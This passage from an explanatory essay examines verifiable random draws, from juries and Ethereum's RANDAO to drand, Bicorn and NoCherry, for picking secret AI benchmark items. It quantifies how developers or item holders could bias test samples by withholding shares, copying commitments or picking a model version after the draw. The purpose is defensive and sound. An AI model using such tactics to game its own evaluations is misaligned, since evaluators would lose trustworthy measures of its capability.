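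If the draw restarts when a party withholds its share, a developer that reveals last does best by revealing its share when the sample would give it an above-average score and withholding it otherwise. Half the time, it keeps a sample whose score averages 0.80 standard deviations above the mean. The other half, it gets a new sample with an expected score equal to the mean, so its expected gain is 0.40 standard deviations, or 0.9 points. If the parties instead finish the draw without the missing share, the developer can choose the better of two known samples, for an expected gain of 0.56 standard deviations, or 1.3 points. Three colluding parties can choose the best of eight known samples, for an expected gain of 1.42 standard deviations, or 3.3 points.

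The last column of the table gives the chance of scoring at least 72 per cent, since a contract or safety rule might depend on such a threshold.

| What the dishonest side can do | Gain in standard deviations | Gain in points | Chance of scoring 72% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a single fair draw | 0 | 0 | 21% |
| One party forces a blind redraw | 0.40 | 0.9 | 37% |
| One party chooses between two known samples | 0.56 | 1.3 | 37% |
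| Three parties force blind redraws in turn | 0.79 | 1.8 | 60% |
| Three parties choose among eight known samples | 1.42 | 3.3 | 84% |

A gain of 0.9 points is smaller than the ordinary noise in a test of this size, so nobody could spot it in a single score. It can still change the order of two closely matched models, and a developer that withholds whenever doing so helps it will gain that much on average in every test. Withholding is much more effective when a model must reach a threshold to pass. Three colluding parties can then raise its chance of passing from one in five to more than four in five without improving the model.

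Smaller tests are easier to distort. In the earlier example of 50 items drawn from a 338-item bank, with a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, the blind redraw shifts the score by an average of 2.6 points, choosing between two samples shifts it by 3.7, and choosing among eight shifts it by 9.3.

A developer that withholds half the time would soon attract attention. But if it withholds only when the sample is in the worst tenth, it still gains 0.18 standard deviations on average, or 0.4 points, and it can blame the occasional failure on its network.

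All these figures assume that the developer knows how its model does on each item in the bank. Without that knowledge, the developer has no reason to prefer one sample to another. A company that holds some of the items, as OpenAI does with FrontierMath, can find out by running its model on them beforehand. Freezing the model does not prevent this, and it makes the company's forecast of the score more reliable because the version it tried is the one that will be tested.

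If the developer knows the outcome on only a random share q of the bank, its gain from withholding is still √q times the full gain. Knowing half the items gives 71 per cent of the full gain, and knowing a quarter gives half. To make withholding pointless, the tester would have to keep nearly the whole bank secret and also prevent developers from guessing the outcome from an item's subject or difficulty.

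### Signing somebody else's commitment

A party can carry out the second attack without refusing anything. In the jury draw, each party's commitment is H(Draw, mask, share). Draw, the description of the draw, lists all the parties, but nothing in the hash identifies which one made the commitment.

Suppose a prosecutor and a defence lawyer are drawing one of two candidates. The prosecutor waits for the defence's commitment, signs the same hash with his own key, and sends it back as his own, without knowing what number it contains. When the defence reveals its mask and share, he sends the same mask and share. His signature is valid and his hash matches. The total is twice the defence's share, so the remainder after dividing by two is 0 and the first candidate always wins. The defence lawyer picked a random number and kept it secret until the reveal, as the protocol requires, but still had no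 influence on the result.

With two parties and five candidates, copying the other party's number gains nothing, because doubling the numbers 0 to 4 and dividing by five still leaves each remainder once. If the list has an even number of entries, copying rules out every odd position. In the earlier list of twelve entries for four judges, this would raise judge B's chance from 1/4 to 1/3 and lower judge C's from 1/4 to 1/6. An accomplice who contributes a 1 would reverse this by moving every result to an odd position. More copies can fix the result even when the number of entries is odd. If five parties draw from five candidates and four of them copy the fifth, the total is always a multiple of five, so the first candidate wins.

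This attack is a deduction from the published formula; Silva and colleagues do not describe it. The draw's identifier prevents parties from reusing a commitment from an earlier draw, and the signatures prevent forgery, but neither stops a party from signing another party's commitment as its own in the same draw. The published protocol includes no test for such duplicates, though a programmer might add one.

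The same mistake has occurred in working software. *Rigging RANDAO*, a blog post by the software company Revelry, describes how one of the company's developers found the flaw in the coin-flipping feature of Keybase, a messaging service, and in the original code of RANDAO, a program for drawing random numbers on a blockchain. Both combined the secret numbers with XOR, which compares two binary numbers digit by digit and writes a 1 wherever they differ, so two identical numbers cancel out to zero. If Bob copies Alice's commitment, their numbers cancel and the result is the number a third player, Charlie, committed to, so Bob and Charlie can choose it in advance.

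Keybase and the maintainers of the RANDAO code both responded by rejecting duplicates. Revelry considered it more elegant to add the numbers and take a remainder, since identical numbers do not cancel when added. With two candidates, however, this is the same operation as XOR, and identical numbers still cancel because their sum is even.

A better repair is to include the party's identity in the hash, so that the commitment becomes H(Draw, party, mask, share). If the prosecutor copies the defence's hash and later repeats its mask and share, the check will use his name instead of the defence's and the hashes will not match. The parties should also reject duplicates, since two honest parties would practically never produce the same hash. Rejecting duplicates is weaker on its own, because a dishonest server operator could pass the copy on first and make the honest party's commitment look like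 the duplicate.

### Different commitments to different people

A party can also sign two different commitments for the same draw and send one to the prosecutor and the other to the defence. If it later opens each commitment to the side that received it, the two sides will calculate different results. Silva and colleagues treat this as a way of blocking the draw. Their method cannot prevent it, but the two signatures reveal the cheating once the others compare them.

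If the parties wait until after the reveal to compare the commitments they received, the cheat has already seen the shares, and a restart gives it the same second chance as withholding its own share would. It could even wait for a result it dislikes and then point out the conflict itself. The parties can avoid this if, before anyone reveals a share, they exchange lists of all the commitments they have received.

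### Withholding where money is at stake

The best evidence on whether people exploit these opportunities comes from Ethereum, a large cryptocurrency network. Its participants, called validators, put up deposits called stake, which totaled roughly $80 billion in 2026. Every 12 seconds, one validator gets the right to add a block of transactions and earn the fees. These turns are called slots, and 32 of them make an epoch. A descendant of the original RANDAO program, also called RANDAO, assigns the slots to validators.

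Each validator that adds a block also adds a number to the running random value. This number is a hash of the validator's signature on the epoch's serial number, so the validator cannot choose it. Copying is also impossible, since nobody else can produce that signature. The validator can only choose whether to add the block or skip it. Someone who controls the last k slots of an epoch can therefore choose among 2ᵏ random values, just as three colluding jury parties can choose among eight results. The value at the end of an epoch determines who gets the slots two epochs later.

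Alpturer and Weinberg (2024), in *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum*, calculated how much a validator could gain by manipulating the draw perfectly. With 5 per cent of the stake it would get 5.048 per cent of the slots, with 10 per cent 10.19, and with 20 per cent 20.68. The gains are small because the validator rarely gets the opportunity and loses a block's earnings each time it skips. Even with a fifth of the stake, it controls the last three slots in fewer than one epoch in a hundred. A developer with a permanent seat in a test draw would be better placed, because it could hold back its share in every draw and would lose nothing by doing so unless the rules imposed a penalty.

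In *Forking the RANDAO* (2025), Nagy, Tapolcai and colleagues searched Ethereum's public records from September 2022 to October 2024 for signs of manipulation. The largest operator, a staking pool called Lido, had 47,694 opportunities to withhold blocks. When Lido added all its blocks at the end of an epoch, anyone could calculate what would have happened if it had withheld some. The researchers found 12,883 cases in which withholding would have been more profitable.

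They also looked at what happened when operators did skip slots. Lido missed at least one of its final slots in 80 of the epochs tested, and received 746 slots in the corresponding later epochs, compared with about 752 expected by chance. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, received 222 slots, compared with an expected 228. Nagy and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence of manipulation by anyone. Alpturer and Weinberg also saw no rise in missed blocks towards the end of an epoch.

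These tests can rule out systematic cheating by the operators examined, but not occasional cheating. When a validator skips a block, the validator's number stays secret, so outsiders cannot calculate the result it avoided. A single skip also looks the same as a failed connection. The jury draw has the same problem, because a party's commitment keeps its share hidden if the party never reveals it.

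We can also infer little from the restraint on Ethereum about how parties would act when the prize is larger. In 2023 Toni Wahrstätter pointed out in *Selfish Mixing and RANDAO Manipulation*, a post on Ethereum's research forum, that a manipulator might want one specific slot, such as the one in which a new token goes on sale. *Slot a la carte* (Tapolcai, Ladóczki and Nagy, 2025) presents a strategy for getting such a slot. The attacker starts several epochs ahead and uses each choice partly to win slots that will help with the next choice. It can also push other validators' blocks off the chain, which amounts to suppressing an honest party's share as well as withholding its own.

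The forum summary *RANDAO target slot attack analysis* reports simulations in which an attacker with 28 per cent of the validators had about 24 random values to choose from on average and won its chosen slot 65 per cent of the time. With 33 per cent, the attacker succeeded 99.5 per cent of the time. Nobody has reported such an attack, but the simulations show that a modest average gain can greatly understate the danger when the attacker cares about a single result.

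The newest work, *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, 2026), reaches a similar conclusion by varying the prize. It compares an attacker who earns the same from every block with one who earns a large bonus for five blocks in a row. With 30 per cent of the stake, the first earns about 5 per cent more than it would by behaving honestly, and the second about 10 per cent more. The size of the bonus is an illustration, not an estimate. The paper also calculates that penalties for skipping blocks near the end of an epoch could make honesty the most profitable choice again, but the penalty has to grow with the attacker's stake and with the prize. In an AI test, the penalty would have to outweigh whatever a developer stands to gain from a better score or from passing a threshold, which outsiders would find hard to estimate.

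## Which schemes stop a withheld share from changing the draw?

The least demanding schemes still let the last party withhold its share, but penalize it for doing so or make it less likely to be last. More demanding schemes let the other parties finish the draw without the last party.

### Deposits

In a deposit scheme, each party hands over money along with its commitment and gets the money back only if it reveals its share. The original RANDAO program worked this way. *Distributed Randomness in Adversarial Settings* (Choi, 2025) states that such schemes assume every party acts only for profit.

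The forfeited deposit must exceed what a party can gain by withholding its share. In the earlier test, the model has a 21 per cent chance of scoring at least 72 per cent. Suppose reaching that score is worth $10 million to the developer. If the drawn sample would make the model fail, forcing a redraw whose result the developer can't predict is worth 21 per cent of $10 million, so the deposit must exceed $2.1 million. If the parties instead finish the draw without the missing share, the developer can check beforehand whether the resulting sample lets the model pass, so the deposit must exceed the full $10 million.

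Choi considers this workable for a lottery, where everyone knows the prize, but less so for a public service whose users could have any amount at stake. Honest parties lose money too if their connection fails, and a cheat could try to block a rival's reveal to make the rival lose its deposit. Someone must also hold the deposits and be willing to confiscate them.

A later design, Economically Viable Randomness, lets roughly two thirds of the parties finish the draw without the rest. But the same two thirds could secretly pool their information and learn the result early. To deter this, any member of the conspiracy can report it and collect a reward, and all the others lose their deposits. Choi explains that the scheme only works if nobody can make more from cheating than a third of the total deposits.

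### A random order of reveals

Lee and Gee (2025), in *Commit-Reveal²*, combine deposits with a random order, so that a party cannot simply wait to be last. Each party hashes its secret number to get an inner commitment, and hashes that again to get an outer one. The draw has three stages:

1. Every party publishes its outer commitment.
2. Every party reveals its inner commitment, and the others check that it hashes to the outer one. A formula turns the full set of inner commitments into an order.
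3. The parties reveal their secret numbers in that order, and the hash of all the numbers is the result.

With four parties, a single cheating party comes last a quarter of the time. In the earlier 400-item test, this would cut its average gain from a blind redraw to about 0.2 points, down from 0.9. But if three of the four parties colluded, one of them would still come last three-quarters of the time and could withhold its number as before.

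The order is open to the same attack. The last party to reveal its inner commitment can work out the order before anyone else and refuse to reveal if it dislikes the result. Refusing helps it if the rules let it rejoin after a restart, or if it has an accomplice who stays in the draw.

Lee and Gee left formal security proofs and an analysis of the incentives to future work. They measured the cost on Ethereum at about $4.46 for a draw with three parties, at late 2024 prices. That figure is for a version in which a leader collects the numbers privately and submits them together. Whatever the order, the leader sees the result first and could decline to submit it.

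### Letting the others rebuild a missing share

Withholding a share doesn't change the draw if the other parties can recover it. With secret sharing, each party splits its share into pieces and gives one to each of the others before anyone reveals a share. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. Its simplest form relies on the fact that two points determine a line.

In the jury draw with five candidates, the bar council's share was 4. The council picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line f(x) = 4 + 3x, with all arithmetic mod 5. It sends the prosecutor f(1) = 2, the defence f(2) = 0 and the judge f(3) = 3. If the council later refuses to reveal its share, the prosecutor and the defence can combine their pieces to recover it. The difference between their pieces is the slope, 0 − 2 = −2, which is 3 mod 5. Subtracting the slope from the prosecutor's piece gives f(0) = 2 − 3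 = −1, which is 4 mod 5, the council's share. The prosecutor alone learns nothing about the share, because for every possible share exactly one slope would have given him a 2. To require three pieces, the parties use a parabola instead of a line, and to require t pieces, a curve of degree t − 1.

A dishonest party could hand out pieces that do not lie on one line, so that different people would recover different numbers. *Scalable Bias-Resistant Distributed Randomness*, by Syta, Jovanovic and colleagues, addresses this with a protocol called RandShare. Each party also publishes commitments to its curve, which the others use to check their pieces. The parties then vote on whose pieces are good, and honest parties disclose no pieces until the vote has settled which shares will count. After that, nobody can stop the draw or change its result. RandShare needs 3f + 1 parties in all to withstand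 f dishonest ones, so four parties can withstand one and seven can withstand two.

The number of messages in RandShare grows with the cube of the number of parties, so Syta and colleagues designed RandHound for larger groups. An organiser, such as a lottery company, divides the participating servers into groups that share secrets internally. With 512 servers in groups of 32, a draw took 240 seconds and checking it took another 76. The organiser must first publish the details of the draw, including the date and the list of servers, so that it cannot secretly run the draw again. But Choi points out that the organiser sees the result before publishing it and can still abort. RandHound therefore leaves only the organiser able to withhold the result, although the public would notice that an announced draw had produced none.

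If too many parties collude, secret sharing can give them more power over the result than they would get by withholding shares in the plain jury draw. A coalition with enough pieces can rebuild the honest parties' shares. If it does so before settling its own shares, it can choose its own to produce any result it likes.

### Threshold beacons

A randomness beacon is a public service that publishes new random values on a schedule. In a threshold beacon, a set number of the operators, called the threshold, must cooperate to produce each value. The League of Entropy runs a threshold beacon called drand. The League describes itself as a coalition of 15 independent organisations in drand's *Join us as a partner!* Drand's quicknet service has published a value every three seconds since August 2023. In October 2023, its threshold was 12 of 22 nodes, the computers that the members run, according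 to *`quicknet` is live on the League of Entropy mainnet* (Romailler, 2023). The service was still running in August 2025, when drand's *Verifying the `quicknet` beacons on Ethereum* (2025) appeared.

The operators use secret sharing only once, to create a signing key:

1. Each operator picks a secret number and sends pieces of it to the others. The private key is the sum of these numbers, but no operator ever has the whole key, only a piece of it. Everyone knows the matching public key.
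2. Every three seconds, each operator signs the number of the current round with its piece of the key and sends this partial signature to the others.
3. Anyone who has 12 partial signatures can combine them into a full signature. The hash of the full signature is the random value.
4. Anyone can check the full signature against the public key.

If s is the private key, sᵢ is operator i's piece of it, and H(r) is the round number r after hashing, the partial signature is H(r)^(sᵢ). Twelve of them combine as

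H(r)^(λ₁s₁) × H(r)^(λ₂s₂) × … × H(r)^(λ₁₂s₁₂) = H(r)^s,

where the λs are public weights that depend only on which twelve operators took part. Any other twelve would arrive at the same H(r)^s. An operator that stays silent therefore changes nothing, as long as twelve others take part.

A coalition of twelve operators could learn values early but could not choose them. By pooling their pieces, they could compute the key and then the value of any future round, even years ahead. But each round number has only one valid signature, so a different value would fail the check against the public key. Operators could influence the values only while creating the key, and drand's *Security Model* assumes that fewer than half of them are dishonest at that point.

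Knowing a value early is useful if anything else about the draw is still undecided. Suppose a court announces that it will use tomorrow's noon value, and then puts its list of candidates in order. An official who knew the value could place a friend in the winning position, and the beacon's records would look normal. An earlier deadline for the list would not help, because anyone with the key already knows every value the beacon will produce.

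To limit this danger, drand recommends that operators regularly exchange their pieces for new ones, so that an intruder has to collect enough of them before the next exchange. The key itself stays the same, and twelve pieces from the same period would still reveal it, so former operators who kept their old pieces remain a risk. Choi is sceptical about relying on an honest majority and cites the 2022 theft of $625 million from Ronin, a network for the game Axie Infinity, as a case where that assumption failed.

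Operators can also halt the beacon, which takes 11 absent nodes when the threshold is 12 out of 22. An attacker could knock honest nodes offline until only its own partial signature is missing. It would then see the value first and could decide when to release it. The delay would not change the value, so a draw that waits for a particular round number is safe. If the draw instead used the next available value, the attacker could skip a round it disliked.

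### Delay functions

A delay function is a calculation whose many steps each depend on the result of the one before, so using more computers does not make it faster. The usual choice is repeated squaring, which starts with a number g, squares it, squares the result, and so on T times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number N at each step. The final result is the remainder when g^(2^T) is divided by N. Anyone who knew the prime factors of N could take a shortcut, so the parties must choose N in a way that hides its factors from everyone, or use a related kind of arithmetic that has no such secret. A verifiable delay function also produces a proof that lets others check the result quickly.

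Lenstra and Wesolowski's 2015 protocol Unicorn uses a delay instead of commitments. All parties publish their random numbers openly before a deadline, and a slow function turns the combined numbers into the result. The last party can see everyone else's number but cannot find out before the deadline how its own would affect the result. However, somebody has to run the slow calculation for every draw.

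Bicorn, one of the protocols in Choi's dissertation, needs it only if somebody withholds. It uses timed commitments, which anyone can open without the owner's help after a long enough calculation:

1. Before the first draw, somebody computes h = g^(2^T) and publishes it. The parties can use it in every later draw.
2. Each party picks a secret number a and publishes the commitment c = g^a.
3. The parties reveal their secret numbers. If all of them do so, anyone can check the commitments, compute h^a for each party, and multiply these values together to get the result almost at once.
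4. If any party withholds its number, anyone can multiply all the commitments together and square the product T times.

The last two steps give the same result because (g^a)^(2^T) = (g^(2^T))^a = h^a. One slow calculation is enough no matter how many parties withhold their shares, and withholding only delays the result.

In this simple form, the last party to commit could still cheat, much like the prosecutor who copied the defence's commitment. That party could choose a c that cancels out all the others and leaves a value for which it had already done the slow calculation. One of Choi's remedies is to add an earlier round in which every party publishes a hash of its c.

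A party that withholds its number can also compute the result as soon as the others have revealed theirs, while everyone else has to wait for the slow calculation. This head start does not let it change the result, but anyone betting or trading on the outcome should assume that a cheat already knows it.

Bicorn is consistent with Cleve's theorem because timed commitments make the fallback result the same as the real one. Choi also cites a 2025 proof by Bonneau and colleagues that a coin toss can stay fair against a dishonest majority only if a delay function exists, so a protocol of this kind needs one.

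The guarantee holds only if opening a timed commitment by force takes longer than the commitment stage, as two cryptographers explain in an overview for a16z crypto, an investment firm. Suppose the parties have ten minutes to commit and the calculation takes an ordinary machine an hour. An attacker with hardware more than six times as fast could open the others' commitments before making its own, then choose its number to get the draw it wants. Choi notes that the assumptions about hardware speed and the security of delay functions are still relatively new. His comparison also lists Bicorn and drand, but not plain commit-reveal, as insecure against quantum computers.

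Tezos, a cryptocurrency network, combines a delay function with its own version of RANDAO. According to Tezos' *Randomness generation*, participants commit to random numbers in one cycle and reveal them during the first 400 blocks of the next. Anyone who fails to reveal loses that cycle's rewards for confirming blocks. The network hashes the revealed numbers together, and anyone may run the result through a delay function with a difficulty of 2.4 billion squarings and publish the answer with a proof. The hash of that result and the answer becomes the seed for later random choices.

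Tezos does not recover missing numbers, so the last party can still choose between two seeds. But if the delay calculation takes longer than the reveal stage, that party has to choose without knowing what either seed will be. If nobody publishes the result in time, the network falls back on the combined numbers alone, which the last party could have worked out before deciding whether to reveal. One honest participant who runs the calculation is enough to prevent this, and the first to publish a correct result earns a reward.

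### Seven parties

Suppose seven parties need to make a draw. They could use the plain commit-reveal protocol, run a threshold beacon in which any four of them can produce a value, or use Bicorn. The table shows how many would have to collude to block the draw, foresee its result or bias it. Foreseeing means knowing the result before anyone has revealed anything.

| Scheme | Block | Foresee | Bias |
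|---|---|---|---|
| Plain commit-reveal | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 4-of-7 threshold beacon | 4 | 4 | Impossible once the key exists |
| Delay-based (Bicorn) | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The last row assumes that no party can compute much faster than expected. Under plain commit-reveal, if six of the seven parties collude and the rules say to complete the draw using only the revealed shares, the six can choose among up to 2⁶ = 64 results. Under Bicorn, their only advantage is learning the result early.

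The threshold beacon produces results that nobody can choose, but one honest party is not enough to keep them secret. At least four of the seven must be honest. Four colluding parties can foresee a value, and the other three may never find out. Raising the threshold to six would require six parties to collude to foresee a value, but any two could then halt the beacon. In general, with n parties and a threshold of t, it takes t parties to foresee a value and n − t + 1 to block it.

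Adding parties also affects the two guarantees differently. The a16z crypto overview points out that if one honest party is enough, a new participant can only improve security. In a threshold beacon, three new operators allied with a dishonest one weaken security. The overview calls an honest majority a reasonable assumption for a small, vetted group such as the League of Entropy.

### Numbers from outside

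The parties could also take their random number from someone outside the draw. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, runs a beacon that publishes 512 random bits every minute, though NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* still calls it a prototype. Each value is signed and time-stamped, and includes the hash of the previous value, so even NIST cannot change an old one unnoticed. But NIST could know a value before publishing it, or generate a hundred and publish the one it preferred. Syta and colleagues see a problem with trusting one operator this much, especially since the scandal over Dual EC DRBG, a NIST-approved random number generator suspected of containing a back door.

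Users can reduce the problem by combining several beacons. *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019), a draft that NIST was still developing in January 2025, proposes that each value include a commitment to the next one, so that no operator could adapt its value to the others. This works like the jury draw, with beacons as the parties, and an operator could still withhold its value at the last moment.

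*Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer beacon that divides the work among several organisations, and mentions jury selection as a possible use. The University of Colorado first publishes the settings for the analysis. NIST then measures pairs of entangled photons at two stations 110 metres apart, about 15 million times in a minute, and publishes a hash of the data. The university commits to using the next drand value only after that hash is published, then uses the value to distil the data into 512 evenly distributed bits. Each organisation's records include hashes of the others' records, so none can alter its own unnoticed.

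The photon measurements show that nobody could have known the outcomes in advance, unless signals can travel faster than light. Users still have to trust that the detectors' settings were independent of the equipment and that NIST's recording devices were accurate and secure. In the first 40 days, 7,434 of 7,454 attempts succeeded, most of them in 3.5 to 5.5 minutes. Nature published the study in June 2025 with a commentary by Peter Brown. According to Nature Asia (2025), Brown thought that undetected manipulation would require tampering with both the measurement records and the hash chains at several locations. For a jury draw, this division of control matters more than the quantum physics, because ordinary dice are already unpredictable enough.

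Election auditors check a random sample of paper ballots by hand. In some American states, people roll ten-sided dice at a public meeting to produce a starting number for the computer program that picks the ballots. Twenty rolls allow 10²⁰ different starting numbers. Officials must fix the list of ballots before the dice are rolled, the dice must be fair, and anyone who was not in the room has to rely on witnesses or a video.

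Dice can also give the one-honest-party guarantee without cryptography. Choi observes that parties who all announce their numbers at exactly the same moment don't need commitments. Seven rivals come close to this if they each roll their own ten-sided die at the same time, in full view of one another. The last digit of the total is uniformly random if even one of the dice is fair, and nobody can withhold a number that everyone has seen. They should agree beforehand on what to do if a die falls off the table, so that nobody who dislikes the total can use it as an excuse to roll again.

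## How can the draw be applied to secret test items?

Unlike a court, which can publish its list of jurors before the draw, a tester has to keep each item secret at least until the model has answered it, because developers could train on published questions. The tester can instead publish a numbered list of commitments, one for each item, and draw numbers from that list. If the draw picks number 212, everyone knows that the model has to answer item 212, but only the holder of the item bank knows the question.

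Each commitment is a hash of the question, the scoring rule and a salt. If the hash left out the scoring rule, the holder could change the correct answer after seeing the model's answer. Without the salt, a developer that had obtained some of the items could hash them and find their numbers on the list. OpenAI, which has many of the FrontierMath problems, could then tell from the numbers drawn how well its model would do. A list of numbers without commitments would be useless, since the holder could decide after the draw which question to call number 212.

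### Test draws and audit draws

A draw can pick the items that a model has to answer (a test draw) or the items that the holder has to open (an audit draw). To open an item, the holder publishes it with its salt so that anyone can check them against the commitment. Outsiders can then look for wrong answer keys, duplicated questions, or commitments with no question behind them. The developer has the most reason to rig a test draw, because it wants easy items, while the holder has the most reason to rig an audit draw, because it wants outsiders to see only its best work.

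Opening an item uses it up, because every developer can then train on it. If a tester opened 50 of the 338 FrontierMath problems after every test, only 38 would be left for the seventh. But unless the tester prevents it, the developer of the tested model can read the drawn items during the test. In that case the tester loses less by opening them afterwards, and they can also serve as the audit sample because they were drawn at random from the bank.

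### The order of the steps

A test draw from a secret bank has six steps:

1. The holder publishes the commitments to all the items.
2. The developer freezes the model by publishing its hash.
3. The tester publishes the sampling rule, which states how many items to draw, where the randomness will come from, and how to turn it into item numbers.
4. The draw takes place.
5. The model answers the drawn items.
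6. The holder opens items, and anyone can check them against the list.

If the holder commits to the question bank only after the draw, it can assign whichever questions it likes to the drawn numbers. Committing before the draw but after the model is frozen is also risky. Wohnig and colleagues warn that people who write tests for an existing model can choose items to favour or handicap it, so they want the tests to exist before the model's release. Writing the tests first gives the developer time to train on any questions that leak, so it works only if the holder can keep them secret.

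If the developer freezes the model only after seeing the drawn items, it can pick the version that scores best on them. Suppose it has ten versions, each solving a different, unrelated half of a 338-item bank. On 50 drawn items, the best of the ten would score about 60 per cent on average. Developers can also vary the instructions, tools and settings around a model, so the commitment should cover those too.

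If the tester chooses the sampling rule after the randomness is known, it can try twenty rules and keep the sample it likes best, which is the same cheat as making twenty secret draws. If the holder opens the items before the model has answered them, the developer gets the questions in advance. If the holder never opens any, outsiders cannot tell whether the commitments were to real questions.

### From a seed to a sample

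The seed for the draw can come from the sum of several parties' shares or from a beacon value. A pseudo-random number generator turns the seed into a sequence of numbers, and a shuffle uses these numbers to pick a sample of items with no repeats.

Suppose a bank has eight items, the tester needs three, and the generator's first three numbers are 4,214, 9,038 and 1,558. (These numbers are invented, and real ones would be much longer.) The tester starts with the items in order, from 1 to 8. For the first draw, it divides 4,214 by 8, gets a remainder of 6, and counts six places on from the first place, which takes it to item 7. It swaps item 7 with item 1, and item 7, now in first place, is the first item drawn. For the second draw, it does the same with 9,038 and the seven remaining places, dividing by 7 and counting from the second place. The third draw uses 1,558 and the six places left after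 that.

| Draw | Number | Places left | Remainder | List after the swap | Item drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,214 | 8 | 6 | **7** 2 3 4 5 6 1 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 9,038 | 7 | 1 | **7 3** 2 4 5 6 1 8 | 3 |
| 3 | 1,558 | 6 | 4 | **7 3 1** 4 5 6 2 8 | 1 |

The model has to answer items 7, 3 and 1. Anyone who knows the seed and the rule can repeat the calculation and get the same three numbers.

The remainders are not quite equally likely, for the same reason as when the jury draw uses masks alone. The tester can easily correct this. If the generator produces numbers from 0 to 9,999 and the tester is dividing by 7, the tester skips any number from 9,996 upwards and uses the generator's next output. Because 9,996 is a multiple of 7, the numbers from 0 to 9,995 give each remainder equally often.

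### Fixing the list before the randomness exists

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, has long used a similar draw to pick the ten voting members of its nominating committee each year from around a hundred volunteers. *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004) describes the procedure. The organiser publishes a numbered list of volunteers and an exact formula, and names lotteries that have not yet taken place. Once the winning numbers come out, anyone can put them into the formula and find out who is on the committee.

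Eastlake insists that nobody may add or remove a name after the list is published, because the formula divides by the length of the list. In the example above, withdrawing item 8 after the draw would change the sample from 7, 3 and 1 to 1, 4 and 6. If the tester draws 50 items from 338, a holder who could withdraw any one item after the draw could choose from up to 52 different samples, including the original. The number is no higher because the formula picks the same 50 places on every list of 337, so many withdrawals produce the same sample. Eastlake writes that even a change made before the lottery "just smells bad", and he recommends leaving doubtful names on the list and skipping them if the draw picks them.

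He also says that three or four sources of randomness are enough and that ten are too many, because each one may be late or cancelled. He advises that the last source to become available should be hard to influence and should supply much of the randomness. Otherwise, someone with a little control over it could work out which value to aim for. Stock prices have caused problems in practice because of trading suspensions, mergers and changes in rounding.

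The seed also has to be long enough to produce every possible sample. Picking ten people from a hundred takes 44 random bits, although Eastlake considers 40 sufficient in practice. Picking 50 items from 338 takes about 200 bits, so a 256-bit hash is long enough.

NIST recommends a similar procedure for users of its beacon. They first publish a statement S explaining exactly how they will use the beacon's value from a stated future time. When that value, R, appears, they calculate the seed as

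Z = Hash(S‖R),

where ‖ means that R is written directly after S. For an AI test, S could contain the hash of the list of commitments, the hash of the frozen model and the sampling rule. Two testers who used the same beacon value would then get unrelated samples, and neither could pass off its draw as one for a different bank or model.

NIST also suggests a safeguard for users who fear that the beacon's operator might know R in advance. The user can include a commitment to a secret value in S and reveal the value after the beacon publishes R. The secret value also goes into the seed, so the operator can no longer predict the sample. But this brings back the problem of withholding, because the user learns the sample before anyone else and could refuse to reveal the secret if it dislikes the result.

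A faulty item causes less disruption if the tester selects items by sorting them rather than by their positions in the list. Thomson (2023), in *A Verifiable Random Selection Process*, a proposal that has since expired, suggested hashing each label together with the seed and taking the labels with the lowest hashes. Removing one label then leaves the order of the others unchanged. The labels must still be fixed before the seed is known. If the labels were commitments, a holder who already knew the seed could keep a bad item out of the sample by changing that item's salt.

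Replacements are a weak point in any of these methods. Thomson notes that the organiser knows who the substitute will be, so could make little effort to confirm that the original choice is available. A holder who can declare a drawn item faulty has the same power over a test. The tester can limit this power by settling all complaints about faulty items before anyone sees the model's answers.

### How NoCherry proves when the list was fixed

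A hash does not show when somebody made it. A holder who already knew the beacon's value could rewrite its list thousands of times until the sample looked good, and then claim that the list was old. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, address this with a protocol called NoCherry. They built it for audit draws, in which the holder of a private bank opens a sample to support its claims about the rest, and outsiders suspect it of cherry-picking. It works as follows:

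1. The holder computes a commitment c = H(tag, salt, H(item)) for each item, where the tag is a fixed label and the salt is 32 random bytes. It lists the commitments, adds the share of items to open and the number of the beacon's current round, and signs the whole list.
2. It sends the list to several registration servers, which independent organisations run. Each server checks the signature and records the time of arrival by its own clock. The servers see only the commitments.
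3. When the beacon publishes the value for the selection round, each server calculates which items the holder must open. It then returns a signed receipt containing the list, the arrival time and the selection.
4. The holder publishes the selected items with their salts. Anyone who has these and the receipts can check the whole draw, even if the servers have since shut down.

The beacon is drand's quicknet, which publishes a value every three seconds. A list may reach one server just before a new value comes out and another just after, so if each server used the next value after the list arrived, they would select different samples. NoCherry avoids this by having the holder sign the number of the current round, a, known as the anchor round. Every server then uses the value from round a + 2.

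Suppose round 100 comes out at noon and the holder signs its list one second later. The anchor is 100, and the selection will use round 102, due six seconds after noon. A server accepts the list only if it arrives more than one second before round 102 is due, which leaves the holder four seconds to reach all the servers. A server that gets the list too late must reject it and may not switch to a later round. If the protocol used round a + 1 instead, a holder who signed just before the next value was due would have no time to send the list.

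To select items, the servers hash the signed list together with the beacon's value, much as NIST recommends, and use the result to seed a shuffle like the one above. NoCherry also has a mode that gives each item its own random number, and the holder must open the item if its number falls below a limit. The sample size varies in this mode, but the mode suits a holder who registers items one at a time.

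Apart from the usual assumptions about hashes and signatures, the guarantee depends on trusting the operators of the beacon and of the servers. Enough of the beacon's operators acting together could tell the holder the value in advance. Among the servers whose receipts the outsiders require, at least one must have an operator who reports the arrival time honestly, using a clock accurate to within a second. If all of these operators were dishonest, the holder could wait for the beacon's value, write a list to suit it, and have them all backdate their receipts.

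One honest server is therefore enough, as one honest party is in the jury draw. The beacon needs more than one honest operator, but in return the holder cannot change the sample by withholding a share, because the holder does not contribute one.

A tester could adapt NoCherry to a test draw. The signed list can hold additional information, such as the hash of the frozen model. The receipts identify the selected commitments without revealing the items, so the holder could give the selected items to the model first and open the commitments later. Karamuk and colleagues do not describe this use, and their protocol has no step for checking that the frozen model gave the answers.

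### How many bad items a sample catches

Suppose that k of the n items in a bank are bad, and the holder has to open m of them. The chance that the sample contains at least one bad item is

P = 1 − C(n − k, m) / C(n, m),

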